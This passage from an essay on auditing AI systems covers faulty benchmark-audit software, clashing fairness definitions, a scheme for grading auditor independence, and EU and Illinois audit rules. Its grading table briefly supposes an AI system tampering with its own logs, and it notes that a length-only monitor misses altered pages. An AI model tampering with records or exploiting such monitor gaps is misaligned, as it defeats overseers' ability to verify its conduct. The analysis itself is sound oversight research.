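Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found this kind of mistake in their own work. They were checking five safety benchmarks with two small models, by editing the questions and seeing whether the scores changed when they should. One edit changed how the answer options were labelled. A check at one point in the software suggested that this edit had left only 0.2% of prompts unchanged on one benchmark and 1.8% on another, but it had changed none of the prompts that the scoring program read.

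A second fault was in the software that extracted a model's answers. On one benchmark it recognised only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong, so a model that got everything right would have scored 44%. While fixing the first fault, the researchers introduced a third, which made the measured effect of some edits exactly zero. They noticed it only when they inspected the detailed outputs, and a reader could not have detected it from the final figures.

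The study proposes six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark it tested could pass all six, because two of the checks were not yet in place. The study covers 200 questions per benchmark and one run of each, so it shows that such faults happen but not how common they are.

Auditors can also disagree when their software works perfectly. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, in which the two sides applied different definitions of fairness to the same data. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups.

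The same can happen with the hiring tool that selects 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. Suppose 80% of the people it selects in each group turn out to be good at the job. One auditor could report an impact ratio of 0.6 and call the tool discriminatory, while another could report that its recommendations are equally trustworthy for men and women. An employer that can choose its auditor can therefore choose the definition of fairness, unless the law specifies one, as Local Law 144 does.

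### Grading the auditor

Auditors usually count as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, on how much technology any AI auditor shares with the system, and on how hard the evidence is to falsify. The lowest of these grades becomes the grade of the whole audit. Two of the scales look like this:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
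|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people under review | Nothing, since it is the AI system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tampering by the AI system, but not by the company that holds the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Changes after someone has sealed the record |
| 3 | A separate organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with a right of access | Fabrication before the record is sealed |

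A hiring company that assesses itself from its own logs gets an overall grade of at most 1. If it pays an outside firm to read the same logs, its score on the first scale rises to 2, but its overall grade stays at 1 because it could still have altered the logs. On this view, the Act's logging duty would be more useful if it required sealed logs.

The remaining scale matters because auditors increasingly use AI themselves. If n AI auditors make correlated mistakes, with correlation ρ, they are worth only this many independent ones:

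n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between auditors is 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Under assumptions that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, a typical internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure comes from a model, not real audits, so it illustrates the argument more than it supports it.

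They add that a record can be authentic and still incomplete. In one set of 298 changed web pages, 294 had kept exactly the same length, so a monitor that compared only lengths would have missed those changes. Their audits would therefore state separately what each record covers. A high grade does not measure whether the auditor asked the right questions.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, from 2028. It is the first US state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Illinois could therefore require an outside audit of a model's developer while the EU requires only a self-assessment of a hiring system built on that model. If the developers choose and pay their auditors, as is usual, those audits can't score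 above 2.

### Cost, paperwork and vague thresholds

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only provided more time, with changes that are "more cosmetic than real". The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost a company without one €193,000 to €330,000. That cost would be minor for a large software company but could be prohibitive for a start-up with five employees.

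The European Union acknowledges that the burden has been heavier than expected, but attributes this to delays in issuing standards and setting up authorities, not to the duties themselves. Small companies can now use a shorter form for their technical documents and simplify parts of their quality system. These measures reduce paperwork but not the cost of testing. A careful provider would pay much of that cost anyway, since a company has little basis for selling a system to employers if it has never measured the system's accuracy.

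Another criticism is that companies will produce documents without making their systems any better. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often see documentation as slow and optional. Those who see it that way may fill in the forms badly. A signed test report can describe a test that was too easy, but it still commits the company to a claim that someone can check later, and the company faces a fine if the claim misleads an authority.

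The vagueness of the requirements is harder to defend. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that regulations offer little guidance on how to measure "accuracy" or "fairness". An audit firm gains from that gap, but the complaint is fair. There is good reason to leave thresholds out of the Act, since no single number could suit both a hiring tool and a heart monitor, but that doesn't explain why a provider can declare an accuracy figure without stating how many tests it is based on.
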